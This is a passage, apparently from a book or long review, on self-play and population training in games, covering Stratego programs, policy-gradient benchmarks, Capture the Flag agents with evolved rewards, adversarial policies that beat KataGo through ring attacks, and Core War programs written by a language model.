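In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and placed third in the site's rankings, without human data or search. That result now looks less impressive. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that most strong players had left Gravon by then, and that DeepNash's opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. In a demonstration at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash played at expert level, winning 19 games and losing 9, but most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

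### The policy gradient hypothesis

DeepNash used a specialised algorithm. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) hypothesised that ordinary policy gradient methods, with proper tuning, match or beat deep-learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or counterfactual regret minimisation in two-player zero-sum games with hidden information.

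To test it, they wanted to compute exploitability exactly, because win rates can be circular (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) and a trained adversary gives only a lower bound on exploitability. They wrote software that does this in under two minutes for five games: liar's dice with two five-sided dice per player, and two versions each of tic-tac-toe and three-by-three hex with the opponent's moves hidden. In the classical version, a player who picks an occupied cell tries again; in the "abrupt" version, the player loses the turn. These games have 6 to 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, compared with 936 in Leduc poker.

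Rudolph and colleagues compared seven algorithms:

- neural fictitious play, from Heinrich and Silver;
- the original PSRO, which represented double oracle;
- ESCHER, a deep-learning form of regret minimisation;
- regularised Nash dynamics, from DeepNash;
- PPO, a relative of it called phasic policy gradient, and magnetic mirror descent, which were the three generic policy gradients.

They tried 50 settings of each algorithm, 350 in all, on every game with three random seeds. They then reran the five best settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds. That makes 5,250 + 1,750 = 7,000 runs, each lasting 10 million steps.

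None of the first four algorithms outperformed the generic policy gradients, which performed about as well as one another. ESCHER was uncompetitive in all five games. PSRO did poorly in most, though it sometimes found an equilibrium in classical dark hex, where the first player has a strategy that always wins. Neural fictitious play and regularised Nash dynamics came close to the policy gradients in some games but usually did worse. Matches between the best policies gave similar results.

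The figures below are for two of the games. An exploitability of 1 means that a worst-case opponent wins every game.

| Method | Phantom tic-tac-toe | Abrupt dark hex |
|---|---|---|
| PSRO, median setting | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| PSRO, setting at the best 10 per cent mark | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Magnetic mirror descent (estimate) | about 0.14 | about 0.20 |

The last row comes from a check of the software against the 2022 results. The check used a trained adversary, so the true values may be higher, but magnetic mirror descent also did much better than PSRO in these games in the main experiment, where the measurements were exact. Giving PSRO's best responses up to 20 times as many training games did not help.

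The older methods work when a computer can calculate every step exactly. After 512 iterations without neural networks, fictitious play had an exploitability of 0.10 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.19 in abrupt dark hex, while a version of regret minimisation reached 0.0004 and 0.001. The methods are harder to use with deep learning because fictitious play and double oracle have to solve a whole reinforcement-learning problem at each iteration, and regret minimisation tends to give neural networks noisy training signals.

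Rudolph and colleagues suspect that PPO did poorly in earlier comparisons because of its settings. The best results came with entropy coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. In the 2022 experiments on magnetic mirror descent, PPO did not reliably become less exploitable with more training, but it ran on a library's default settings, which include an entropy coefficient of zero, so the experiments in effect compared a regularised learner with an unregularised one.

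The study is strong evidence about the implementations it tested, but weaker evidence about whole families of methods. Its policy gradients started from an entropy setting that had already worked in two of the games, while neural fictitious play started mostly from settings for Leduc poker. Rudolph and colleagues say they have not established the hypothesis. They note that four of the five games are alike, that they tested only one member of each family, and that longer training might change the ranking of the methods. They also did not test newer versions such as Global PSRO.

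### Longer games

Defenders of leagues can reply that games small enough for exact measurement are too simple to show the purpose of a league. Tic-tac-toe ends within a few moves, so random play soon finds most of the useful strategies. In StarCraft II, a useful new strategy may take thousands of coordinated actions, and an entropy bonus, which only makes individual actions more random, is unlikely to produce one.

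AlphaStar's tests partly support this reply. Its penalty for departing from human play is effectively a magnet, but agents trained by pure self-play still forgot how to beat earlier versions. The penalty may have been too weak for the step size, since nobody reported tuning the two together to stop cycles.

Two later systems show that regularised self-play can handle much longer games than those Rudolph and colleagues used. One is Ataraxos, the Stratego program that Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built. Its regularisation and step sizes start large and shrink during training. The program stayed weak if the researchers reduced the regularisation too slowly. When they reduced it too quickly, the program improved fast at first, then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

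Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him and had time to prepare between games. ROA-Star's early lead in StarCraft shrank in this kind of repeated test. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

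Ataraxos also searches ahead before each move, so its strength does not come from self-play alone. But in Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, Sokota and colleagues first tested the network without search. It won 50-game series against the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world, by 26–21, 36–12 and 29–17, with the rest drawn.

The other system plays Generals.io, a real-time strategy game in which players expand across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained it with PPO and an entropy bonus, always against the current policy. It learned without human games, and its reward depended only on whether it won or lost, although training games averaged about 730 turns. After a week of training on four graphics processors, it led the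 public rankings for ten consecutive weeks and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

The learner did need help with exploration, because an untrained agent moving at random almost never finds a distant base. Straka and colleagues therefore first placed the bases two to six cells apart and gradually moved them to the normal distance. The version they released to play people used an average of the network's weights over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, which beat the latest weights by 65 Elo points on average. They suspect that the average retains responses to opponents the current policy no longer meets. If so, keeping information from past versions still helps, even though the learner never trains against them.

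Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft, with no unit types that counter one another, and nobody has measured either system's exact exploitability. It is still unknown whether a single learner could match AlphaStar's league. But the gradual change in starting distance suggests that learners need some help exploring in long games, though that help need not come from a population.

Whether a learner cycles depends on both the game and the update rule. Rock-paper-scissors is cyclic whatever the value of α, but the learner circles with α = 0 and settles with α = 0.5. The settled policy gives each of the three moves a probability, so even a mixed equilibrium doesn't require coexisting variants. Once the policy stops changing, so does its objective, and the Red Queen dynamics end. The stronger argument for a league is therefore that exploiters can find weaknesses a lone learner would miss.

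## The Capture the Flag population and its evolved rewards

In most of the systems described so far, engineers gave every learner the same reward, usually +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In 2018 DeepMind trained thirty agents together to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the first-person video game Quake III Arena (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*). Each agent had its own reward, which its copies inherited.

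Two teams of two play for five minutes. A player scores by carrying the enemy flag back to their own base while their team's flag is there. Players can tag opponents, who then drop any flag they are carrying and are sent back to their base. The map changes from game to game. Agents see only the screen's pixels and make 4,500 decisions per game, so the final result gives them very little information about which decisions were good. An agent rewarded only for the result did not learn to play.

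### Population-based training

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed population-based training to tune hyperparameters, the settings that control training, such as the learning rate. The method trains several networks at the same time with different settings and compares their scores at intervals. It replaces a weak network's weights and settings with those of a stronger one, changes the copied settings slightly, and resumes training by gradient descent. Copies keep what their parents learned, as in Lamarckian evolution, where offspring inherit traits that their parents acquired.

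The method can raise a score that gradient descent cannot use directly. In a small example from the 2017 paper, the true score is 1.2 − (x² + y²), which is highest when x and y are both zero. Learners can measure this score but can only follow the gradient of a substitute, 1.2 − (h₁x² + h₂y²). Two learners start at x = y = 0.9. One has h = (1, 0) and shrinks only x, while the other has h = (0, 1) and shrinks only y. Each gets stuck at a true score of 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. But if the second learner copies the first one's x and y, it starts with x near zero. Once its h₂ is above zero, it can shrink y too and approach 1.2.

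In Capture the Flag, the true score is the chance of winning and the substitute is an agent's own reward.

### An internal reward for each agent

The game registers thirteen kinds of event. Each agent has a weight for every kind, and when an event happens, the agent's internal reward is the weight for that kind.

| Events | Sign of the weight | Standard Quake points |
|---|---|---|
| The agent captures, picks up or returns a flag | + | 6, 1, 1 |
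| Its teammate captures, picks up or returns a flag | + | 5, 0, 0 |
| The agent tags an opponent with or without the flag | + | 2, 1 |
| An opponent tags the agent with or without the flag | − | 0, 0 |
| Opponents capture, pick up or return a flag | − | 0, 0, 0 |

The reward weight for each event started at a random size between 0.1 and 10, but the engineers chose its sign. Mutation changed a weight by only a fifth, so the population could evolve larger or smaller rewards and penalties but could not turn one into the other.

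Training works on two levels. Reinforcement learning changes agent p's policy to raise its expected internal reward over a game,

E[Σₜ γᵗ w_p(ρₜ)],

where ρₜ is the event at step t, w_p gives the agent's weight for it, and γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Population-based training changes w_p and the hyperparameters to raise the probability that the agent's team wins. The policy itself never receives a reward for winning.

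Teammates and opponents all come from the current population, with no frozen past versions. To set up a game, the system picks one agent at random and then chooses three others with probabilities proportional to

exp(−(P − 0.5)²/(2σ²)), with σ = 1/6,

where P is the first agent's estimated chance of beating the other. An opponent that it would beat 90 per cent of the time is about one-eighteenth as likely to join the game as an equal. The system then splits the four agents into teams at random.

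### One replacement

Periodically, the system compares an agent B with another agent A from the population. It uses their Elo ratings, r_A and r_B, to estimate how often a team of two Bs would beat a team of two As:

P(B beats A) = 1/(1 + 10^(2(r_A − r_B)/400)).

The factor of 2 is there because a team's rating is the sum of its members' ratings.

The paper's supplement sets the threshold for copying at 70 per cent, but the wording is confusing. Read literally, the rule makes an agent copy its rival whenever its own chance of winning is below 70 per cent, so even a slight favourite would copy the weaker agent. The more plausible reading is that an agent copies a rival that would beat it more than 70 per cent of the time. The example below meets both versions, and all its ratings and weights are illustrative.

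Suppose A has a rating of 1,300 and B has 1,180. B's chance of winning is 1/(1 + 10^0.6), or 20 per cent, so B copies A's policy, internal reward and hyperparameters. Each inherited value then has a 5 per cent chance of rising or falling by 20 per cent. In this example, only the penalty for enemy captures changes.

| | Agent A | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for picking up the enemy flag | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
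| Reward for tagging a flag carrier | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Penalty for an enemy capture | −2.5 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |

B's old policy and reward disappear from the population. The new B must play 1,000 games before it can change again, so that its policy has time to adjust to the new reward. If A and B later play each other, their rewards will differ only slightly, and the results will show which version wins more.

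If the thirteen weights mutate independently, about half of all replacements (0.95¹³ = 51 per cent) leave the reward unchanged. Doubling a weight takes four upward mutations in a lineage (1.2⁴ = 2.07). But the starting weights differed by a factor of up to 100, so selection had plenty of variation to act on before any mutations.

This system therefore meets the usual conditions for natural selection, and what it selects includes the rewards themselves.

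### What the evolved rewards added

*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) compared the full agent with simpler versions. An agent trained by self-play with the standard Quake points as its reward improved at first but levelled off below strong human players. In the paper's ratings, the full agent passed the average human after about 100,000 games and strong humans after about 180,000, out of 450,000 games of training.

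The full agent also differed in being trained in a population and in having a network with fast and slow parts, which helped it use its memory. The contribution of each change is clearer in a separate test, where two copies of an agent played without opponents on unfamiliar maps and the researchers counted the flags they captured per match.

| Training | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, Quake points | 9 |
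| Population, Quake points | 14 |
| Population, evolved rewards | 23 |
| Population, evolved rewards, fast and slow network | 37 |

Evolved rewards raised the count from 14 to 23. However, the Quake points give no weight to seven of the thirteen events, including enemy captures. A fixed reward covering all thirteen might have produced some of the same gain, but the experiment did not include one.

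### From picking up flags to defending

Jaderberg and colleagues plotted the relative sizes of three of the thirteen reward weights during training. At first the agents had a large reward for picking up the enemy flag. Later that reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled.

To see how behaviour changed, the researchers cut recorded games into two-second pieces and had a program sort them into 32 groups of similar play. Agents learned early to wait in the enemy base for the flag to reappear. Midway through training they often followed a teammate, but had mostly stopped by the end. Defending the home base became more common again late in training, as the penalty for enemy captures grew. The agents played most like humans after 200,000 games and less like them later in training.

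One could take this as evidence that competition favours denying rivals their gains. In a game that one side must lose, an enemy capture hurts a team about as much as one of its own helps. Selection for winning should therefore favour agents that try to prevent enemy captures, and the evolved reward weights moved in that direction.

But the same changes also make sense as improvements to the training signal. A beginner that rarely reaches the enemy flag needs a reward for picking it up. Once it does so reliably, a large reward may encourage pick-ups that never lead to captures. The penalty for enemy captures has little effect on learning while opponents are too weak to score, and more once they improve. Defence also helps a team score, since a team cannot complete a capture while its own flag is missing. The evolved rewards produced more captures even in the test without opponents, where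 there was nobody to obstruct.

A later soccer experiment also counts against a simple preference for denial. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) trained 32 simple simulated players in two-a-side matches, with separate evolving weights for scoring and conceding. The penalty for conceding fell towards zero at first, although the agents were already competing, and rose only near the end. As in Capture the Flag, the agents learned to attack before they learned to defend. A reward for running towards the ball also became less important once the players had mastered the basics. Long passes became more common, although the agents received no explicit reward for passing.

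If an agent valued preventing enemy captures for its own sake, this would show when defending costs its team the match. With its team one capture behind and 20 seconds left, an agent whose only goal was winning would attack, whereas one that put too much weight on preventing enemy captures might stay home and defend. Jaderberg and colleagues report no test of this kind. The policies learned from the reward weights rather than from wins, so a badly balanced weight could produce such behaviour, but selection would work against it if it lost enough matches.

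It is also unclear how much selection acted on these weights. An agent copies its rival's whole reward along with its policy, so a weight can spread because it belongs to an agent that plays well for other reasons, which biologists call hitchhiking. Liu and colleagues checked for something similar by repeating one soccer experiment with three random seeds. The entropy bonus and the learning rate of the network that predicts future rewards evolved in much the same way each time. They reasoned that a setting with little effect on performance would evolve less consistently. A similar check on the Capture the Flag weights would show whether the doubling was more than chance in one population.

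### Tests against people

Forty people with experience of first-person games took part in five tournaments of eight players. After two practice games against the game's built-in bots, each person played seven games in random teams of humans and agents. Nobody knew which players were agents, and the players could not talk to one another. Pairs of humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of full agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5 per cent chance of winning.

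Some of this advantage came from speed and aim. On average, agents tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans. Agents succeeded in 80 per cent of their attempts, and humans in 48 per cent. When the researchers cancelled enough successful tags to reduce the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than people did. For the 2019 update, Jaderberg and colleagues trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21 per cent of their games against these agents.

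The tournament gave people little time to find the agents' weaknesses, so the researchers also asked two professional games testers to play as a team against a fixed pair of agents. The testers could talk to each other and study how the agents played. After twelve hours of practice, they won 25 per cent and drew 6.3 per cent of games on maps that changed each time.

The two people did much better on a single complex map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours they were winning consistently, having mapped the agents' preferred routes and coordinated their captures to avoid them. The agents had stopped learning and could not change their habits. The 25 per cent figure therefore shows that two people struggled to find a strategy that worked on every map, but not that the agents were hard to exploit in general. The population had no exploiters to look for such predictable routes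 during training.

### Greedy selection and lost diversity

Jaderberg and colleagues acknowledged that keeping the population diverse was difficult and that population-based training is greedy. The method selects settings by their current scores, so it can discard settings that would have done better later.

The learning rate is an example. Lowering it usually improves a network's score at once but slows later progress. In *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training*, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) trained networks to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard benchmark. Population-based training lowered the learning rate too early, and networks that followed its schedule reached 71.7 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.6 per cent for a hand-tuned schedule. When Dalibard and Jaderberg selected part of the population by how fast its networks improved, accuracy rose to 76.5 per cent.

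Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in five simulated robot-movement tasks in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*. They compared populations of 32 agents with 32 independent agents that had random fixed settings and never copied each other. After 50 million steps, population-based training did about as well or better in most tasks. After a billion steps, it had fallen behind in four of the five. In a two-legged walking task, it scored 3,870, while the independent agents scored 7,005. Frequent copying had filled the population with similar agents stuck on the same mediocre solution. Doulazmi and colleagues did better by splitting the population into four groups that replaced agents at different intervals and exchanged some of their members. This version scored 9,545 on the walking task.

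These tasks had no opponents, so the problem may be less severe in Capture the Flag, where improving opponents can make a mediocre solution stop working. But agents in a population of near-copies also face less varied opponents.

Using a single rating to decide which agent copies which causes a different problem, because Elo cannot represent cycles. Liu and colleagues found three soccer teams that beat one another in a loop. Team A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1 per cent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 per cent against A. Their Elo ratings implied that B would beat A 62 per cent of the time. A rule based on these ratings could overwrite an agent with a copy of one that it usually beats or draws with.

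*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) instead scored each agent by its results against an equilibrium mixture of the population. The agent with the lowest score copied the policy of a randomly chosen agent and inherited a mutated mix of both agents' settings, including reward weights. Repeated replacements raised the share of strong players, so opponents became harder to beat as the learners improved.

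Some of the benefit of population-based training comes from luck. Doulazmi and colleagues ran a version in which every agent kept the same hyperparameters and copying transferred only the weights. This version still improved performance in some tasks, because agents whose random exploration had gone badly could copy luckier ones. In Capture the Flag, the agents that trained on Quake points also copied one another, so copying lucky agents cannot by itself explain why evolved rewards raised the flag count from 14 to 23.

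## Adversaries trained against superhuman Go programs

The two games testers who beat the Capture the Flag agents on one map had studied agents that were no longer learning. A neural network can likewise learn to exploit a program that is no longer learning if it trains only against that program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained such an exploiter against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The exploiter won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it.

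In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The Go program KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate each side's chance of winning. A search then plays out the promising moves and the replies to them. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. KataGo trained by playing against itself, and its network learned to predict the moves that the search ranked highest. Its creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026) that the name comes from kata, martial-arts sequences practised without an opponent.

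### Training against a frozen opponent

The adversary started with random weights and learned in much the same way as KataGo, except that it played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so Wang and colleagues needed to run that network on any position, but they didn't need to see its weights.

Training the adversary is like a single step of PSRO with all the weight on one opponent policy, except that the researchers made the opponent stronger in stages. They did this because an adversary that loses every game learns little. It first played early versions from KataGo's published training history, then later ones, and finally the latest version with increasing amounts of search.

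The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's territory. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, KataGo's territory did not count because of the stray stones. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo's. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

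They then trained a second adversary against KataGo with this safeguard. The win rates below are from its games against KataGo without the safeguard. The adversary used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits per move. At 10 million visits, it takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence. The adversary wins 97.3 per cent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which is an average payoff of 0.95 if a win counts +1 and a loss −1. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is therefore at least 0.95, compared with 1 for always throwing rock in rock-paper-scissors.

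### Rings of stones

A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second adversary gets KataGo to form a ring around one of the adversary's own groups, then captures the whole ring. KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and this estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur could save the ring by first capturing the small group inside it.

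Nobody is certain why KataGo misjudges rings, but Wu suspects that its network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups. A group normally survives if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes. An eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. In a ring, however, two eyes that look false by this rule can keep the group alive. Rings are rare in self-play, so the network trains on few exceptions to the rule. Wu says people also find these positions confusing at first but usually understand them quickly once someone explains the idea.

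Other superhuman Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but such a weak player would normally win no games, and its search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than those of its new opponents. A Go expert on the research team learned the attack from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, used it to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several more programs in the same way.

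### A weak player that beats a strong one

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the adversary. If these matchups always went the same way, the game among just these three players would be purely cyclic, like rock-paper-scissors, and the rating method of Balduzzi and colleagues would give all three the same rating.

The adversary's success depends on how many of its opponents are KataGo. Suppose it always beats KataGo and always loses to amateurs, and a share k of its opponents are copies of KataGo while the rest are amateurs. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, its average payoff is k − (1 − k) = 2k − 1, so it wins more than it loses only if k is over half. On an ordinary Go server, the adversary would have a poor rating, and KataGo's rating would barely reflect its vulnerability to the adversary.

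Go players see every move before replying, so perfect play requires no randomness, unlike in rock-paper-scissors. A perfect player who alternated colours would at least break even against any opponent. The cycle exists because KataGo makes mistakes, not because every strategy in Go has a counter.

Wang and colleagues point out that this cycle is hard to reconcile with the spinning-top picture, in which Go becomes more transitive as skill rises. In the simplified layered version of that picture, all three players would have to share a layer, although two of them are weak. Czarnecki and colleagues were unlikely to see such a cycle in their small-board Go sample because it contained no agents trained to exploit another.

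### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. By May 2023, the adversary lost all 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won almost half its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, attacked later networks. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used to train the KataGo network.

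| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | New ring | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
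| May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In the gift attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo gives away two stones where it could normally capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had been effectively dead survives. KataGo's network receives information about which moves the rule forbids, yet it still gives the stones away. The attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

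In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the new ring attack to its training. The larger ring attack still beat the network from that May.

For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played a frozen copy of the latest adversary in 18 per cent of its training games and itself in the rest. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The final adversary still won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536, although its training used about a quarter as much computation as the defended program's. The defence also weakened KataGo in ordinary play. With equal search, the undefended version that the experiment started with won 66 per cent of games against the final defended version.

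Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It started from an early network that did not yet use rings, but it still found a ring attack. It won 81 per cent of games against the defended program at 512 visits, using less than 5 per cent of that program's computation.

For their third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, an architecture that can relate distant points directly. KataGo's network was convolutional, so most of its layers combine information only from neighbouring points, and Wu had suggested that this might explain the trouble with large rings. The transformer program reached the level of top human players when it used 32,768 visits. An adversary adapted to it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, again with rings. The adaptation took a lot of computation, about 410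 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), compared with 563 to train the transformer program. But even the original adversary won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, so convolution is not the cause, or at least not the only one.

### Would a league have found the rings?

Tseng and colleagues now consider self-play a likely cause. A learner whose only opponent is equally strong and reasons in the same way has little reason to explore unusual positions. Exploiters would give it one, and they would probably have had enough computation to find the first ring attack. Finding that attack took 10 to 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo, depending on the estimate, whereas exploiters used three-quarters of the computation in AlphaStar's league.

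Training exploiters alongside KataGo might be less efficient than training them afterwards, though. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on an early KataGo network did not transfer well to later ones. Exploiters in a league could spend much of their time on weaknesses that would have disappeared anyway.

The nine-round experiment was a small league, with self-play, frozen exploiters and a training set that kept games from all previous rounds. The defended program learned to beat each exploiter but remained vulnerable to new ones. This is evidence that a league would have fixed the first vulnerability without making KataGo robust in general. The evidence is limited because each adversary started from its predecessor's weights, so all nine used variations of the same attack. AlphaStar's exploiters restarted from weights trained on human play, which gave them a better chance of finding different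 attacks.

Both groups suggest PSRO and DeepNash's regularised learning as possible remedies, but neither tested them on Go. A Nash mixture helps only if the pool contains a policy that forms rings, so PSRO would still depend on its best-response training to find one. Regularisation discourages cycling, but it's not obvious why it would lead a learner to form rings.

### Do the holes get smaller?

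In the nine-round experiment, each defended version of KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries when it played with at least 16 visits, and each adversary usually beat all the earlier defended versions. The old weaknesses stayed fixed, so the result does not quite fit a comparison made by a commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the attack, who likened patching KataGo to squeezing a balloon, which only moves the bulge. Biologists call this pattern escalation, and it left the two sides' relative standing much the same, as in a Red Queen race. Three adversaries did poorly against the version they had trained to beat, but the final adversary beat those versions too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three did poorly because they had got stuck in training, not because the defence had become stronger.

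The evidence is mixed on whether the remaining vulnerabilities are narrower. The new adversary won only 4 per cent of games against the final defended version at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack had soon worked at high search budgets. But at 256 visits the new adversary won over 60 per cent of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended KataGo. Over a year of continued defence, the win rates of three adversaries against KataGo's official networks at 4,096 visits rose from 47 to 65 and then to 75 per cent. The adversaries had different amounts of training, so the rise doesn't prove that KataGo became easier to beat, but there is no sign that its vulnerabilities steadily narrowed.

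Wu thinks the holes keep appearing because there are too many kinds of ring. Rings differ in their size, their eyes, the number of empty points around each group and the number of groups fighting at once, and these features combine. Training on many examples fixes most positions, but the network still gets some combinations wrong. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computation as the defence in the nine-round experiment, which limited how many kinds of ring the program could learn from. Tseng and colleagues suggest generating attacks with less computation, or using a program that continues to learn while its opponents look for weaknesses.

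### KataGo in 2026

In the interview Go Magic published in March 2026, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved. The Go teacher Nate Morse told Lantz in *Go Lives* (2026) that the most obvious attacks no longer work and that many other weaknesses probably exist. The failure of known attacks is weak evidence of robustness, because KataGo could already resist the original adversary in May 2023, when a retrained one still won almost half its games. The latest official network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024.

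In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Morse told Lantz that ring attacks played no part. Shin succeeded in the second game partly by memorising a long, complicated opening sequence, including KataGo's replies. Self-play had given KataGo no experience of an opponent who prepares this way.

Around August 2026, KataGo's developers released transformer networks. AI Sensei's *Transformers Are Here* describes them as significantly stronger, with fewer misreadings in complicated fights. The vision transformer experiment gives little reason to expect that the new architecture alone will remove the ring weakness.

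## Core War programs evolved by a language model

As in the code-writing version of PSRO, the variants in Digital Red Queen are short programs that a language model writes. Kumar and colleagues had them fight inside a simulated computer. In each round, the method searches for a program that beats the champions of earlier rounds, then adds it to the opponents for the next round. The language model's weights never change. Kumar and colleagues describe the method as a minimal version of earlier self-play algorithms, not as a new one.

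### Core War and its score

Core War is a programming game from 1984. Its programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells, each holding one instruction. The simulator executes one instruction from each warrior in turn. Code and data occupy the same memory, so a warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions or its own. The DAT instruction ends any process that executes it. Some warriors scatter DATs through the memory, some copy themselves to many places, and some scan for opponents before attacking. A warrior can also split into thousands of processes, and it survives as long as one is still running.

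A battle between N warriors lasts up to T = 80,000 steps. At each step, the surviving warriors share N/T units of fitness equally, so the fitness of warrior i is

Fᵢ = (N/T) Σₜ (Aᵢₜ / Σⱼ Aⱼₜ),

where Aᵢₜ is 1 if warrior i is alive at step t and 0 otherwise. Suppose that A, B and C fight, B crashes after 20,000 steps and C crashes after 60,000.

| Steps | Fitness to share | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
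| First 20,000 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Next 40,000 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Last 20,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.00 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

If all three had survived to the end, each would have earned 1. If C had crashed at the same time as B, A would have earned 2.5, so a program earns more when its opponents are eliminated early. A earns the same whether A or C crashed B. Unlike in fictitious play, where a learner's score is an average over separate matches, all the opponents here are in memory together and can damage one another.

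### Keeping the best program of each kind

Small changes to a Core War program often ruin it, and a search that only modifies its current best program tends to get stuck. Kumar and colleagues therefore used MAP-Elites, a search method that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. It sorts programs into a grid by how they behave and keeps the best program in each cell. The grid's axes were the number of processes a program starts and how much of the memory it uses. The search repeats four steps.

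1. Pick a program from the grid at random.
2. Ask the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to modify it.
3. Run the new program against the round's opponents to find its fitness and its cell.
4. Store it if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the program already there. Otherwise discard it.

For example, a single-process program with a fitness of 0.9 replaces one that scores 0.7 in the same cell, even if a program with hundreds of processes scores 1.6 elsewhere in the grid. Descendants of the 0.9 program may eventually beat the one that scores 1.6. When Kumar and colleagues put all programs into a single cell, so that only the best one survived, the search found weaker champions, especially in later rounds.

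Within a round, this is differential reproduction. But the opponents are frozen, as with AlphaEvolve inside PSRO, so a program's fitness doesn't depend on how common its type is.

### From specialists to generalists

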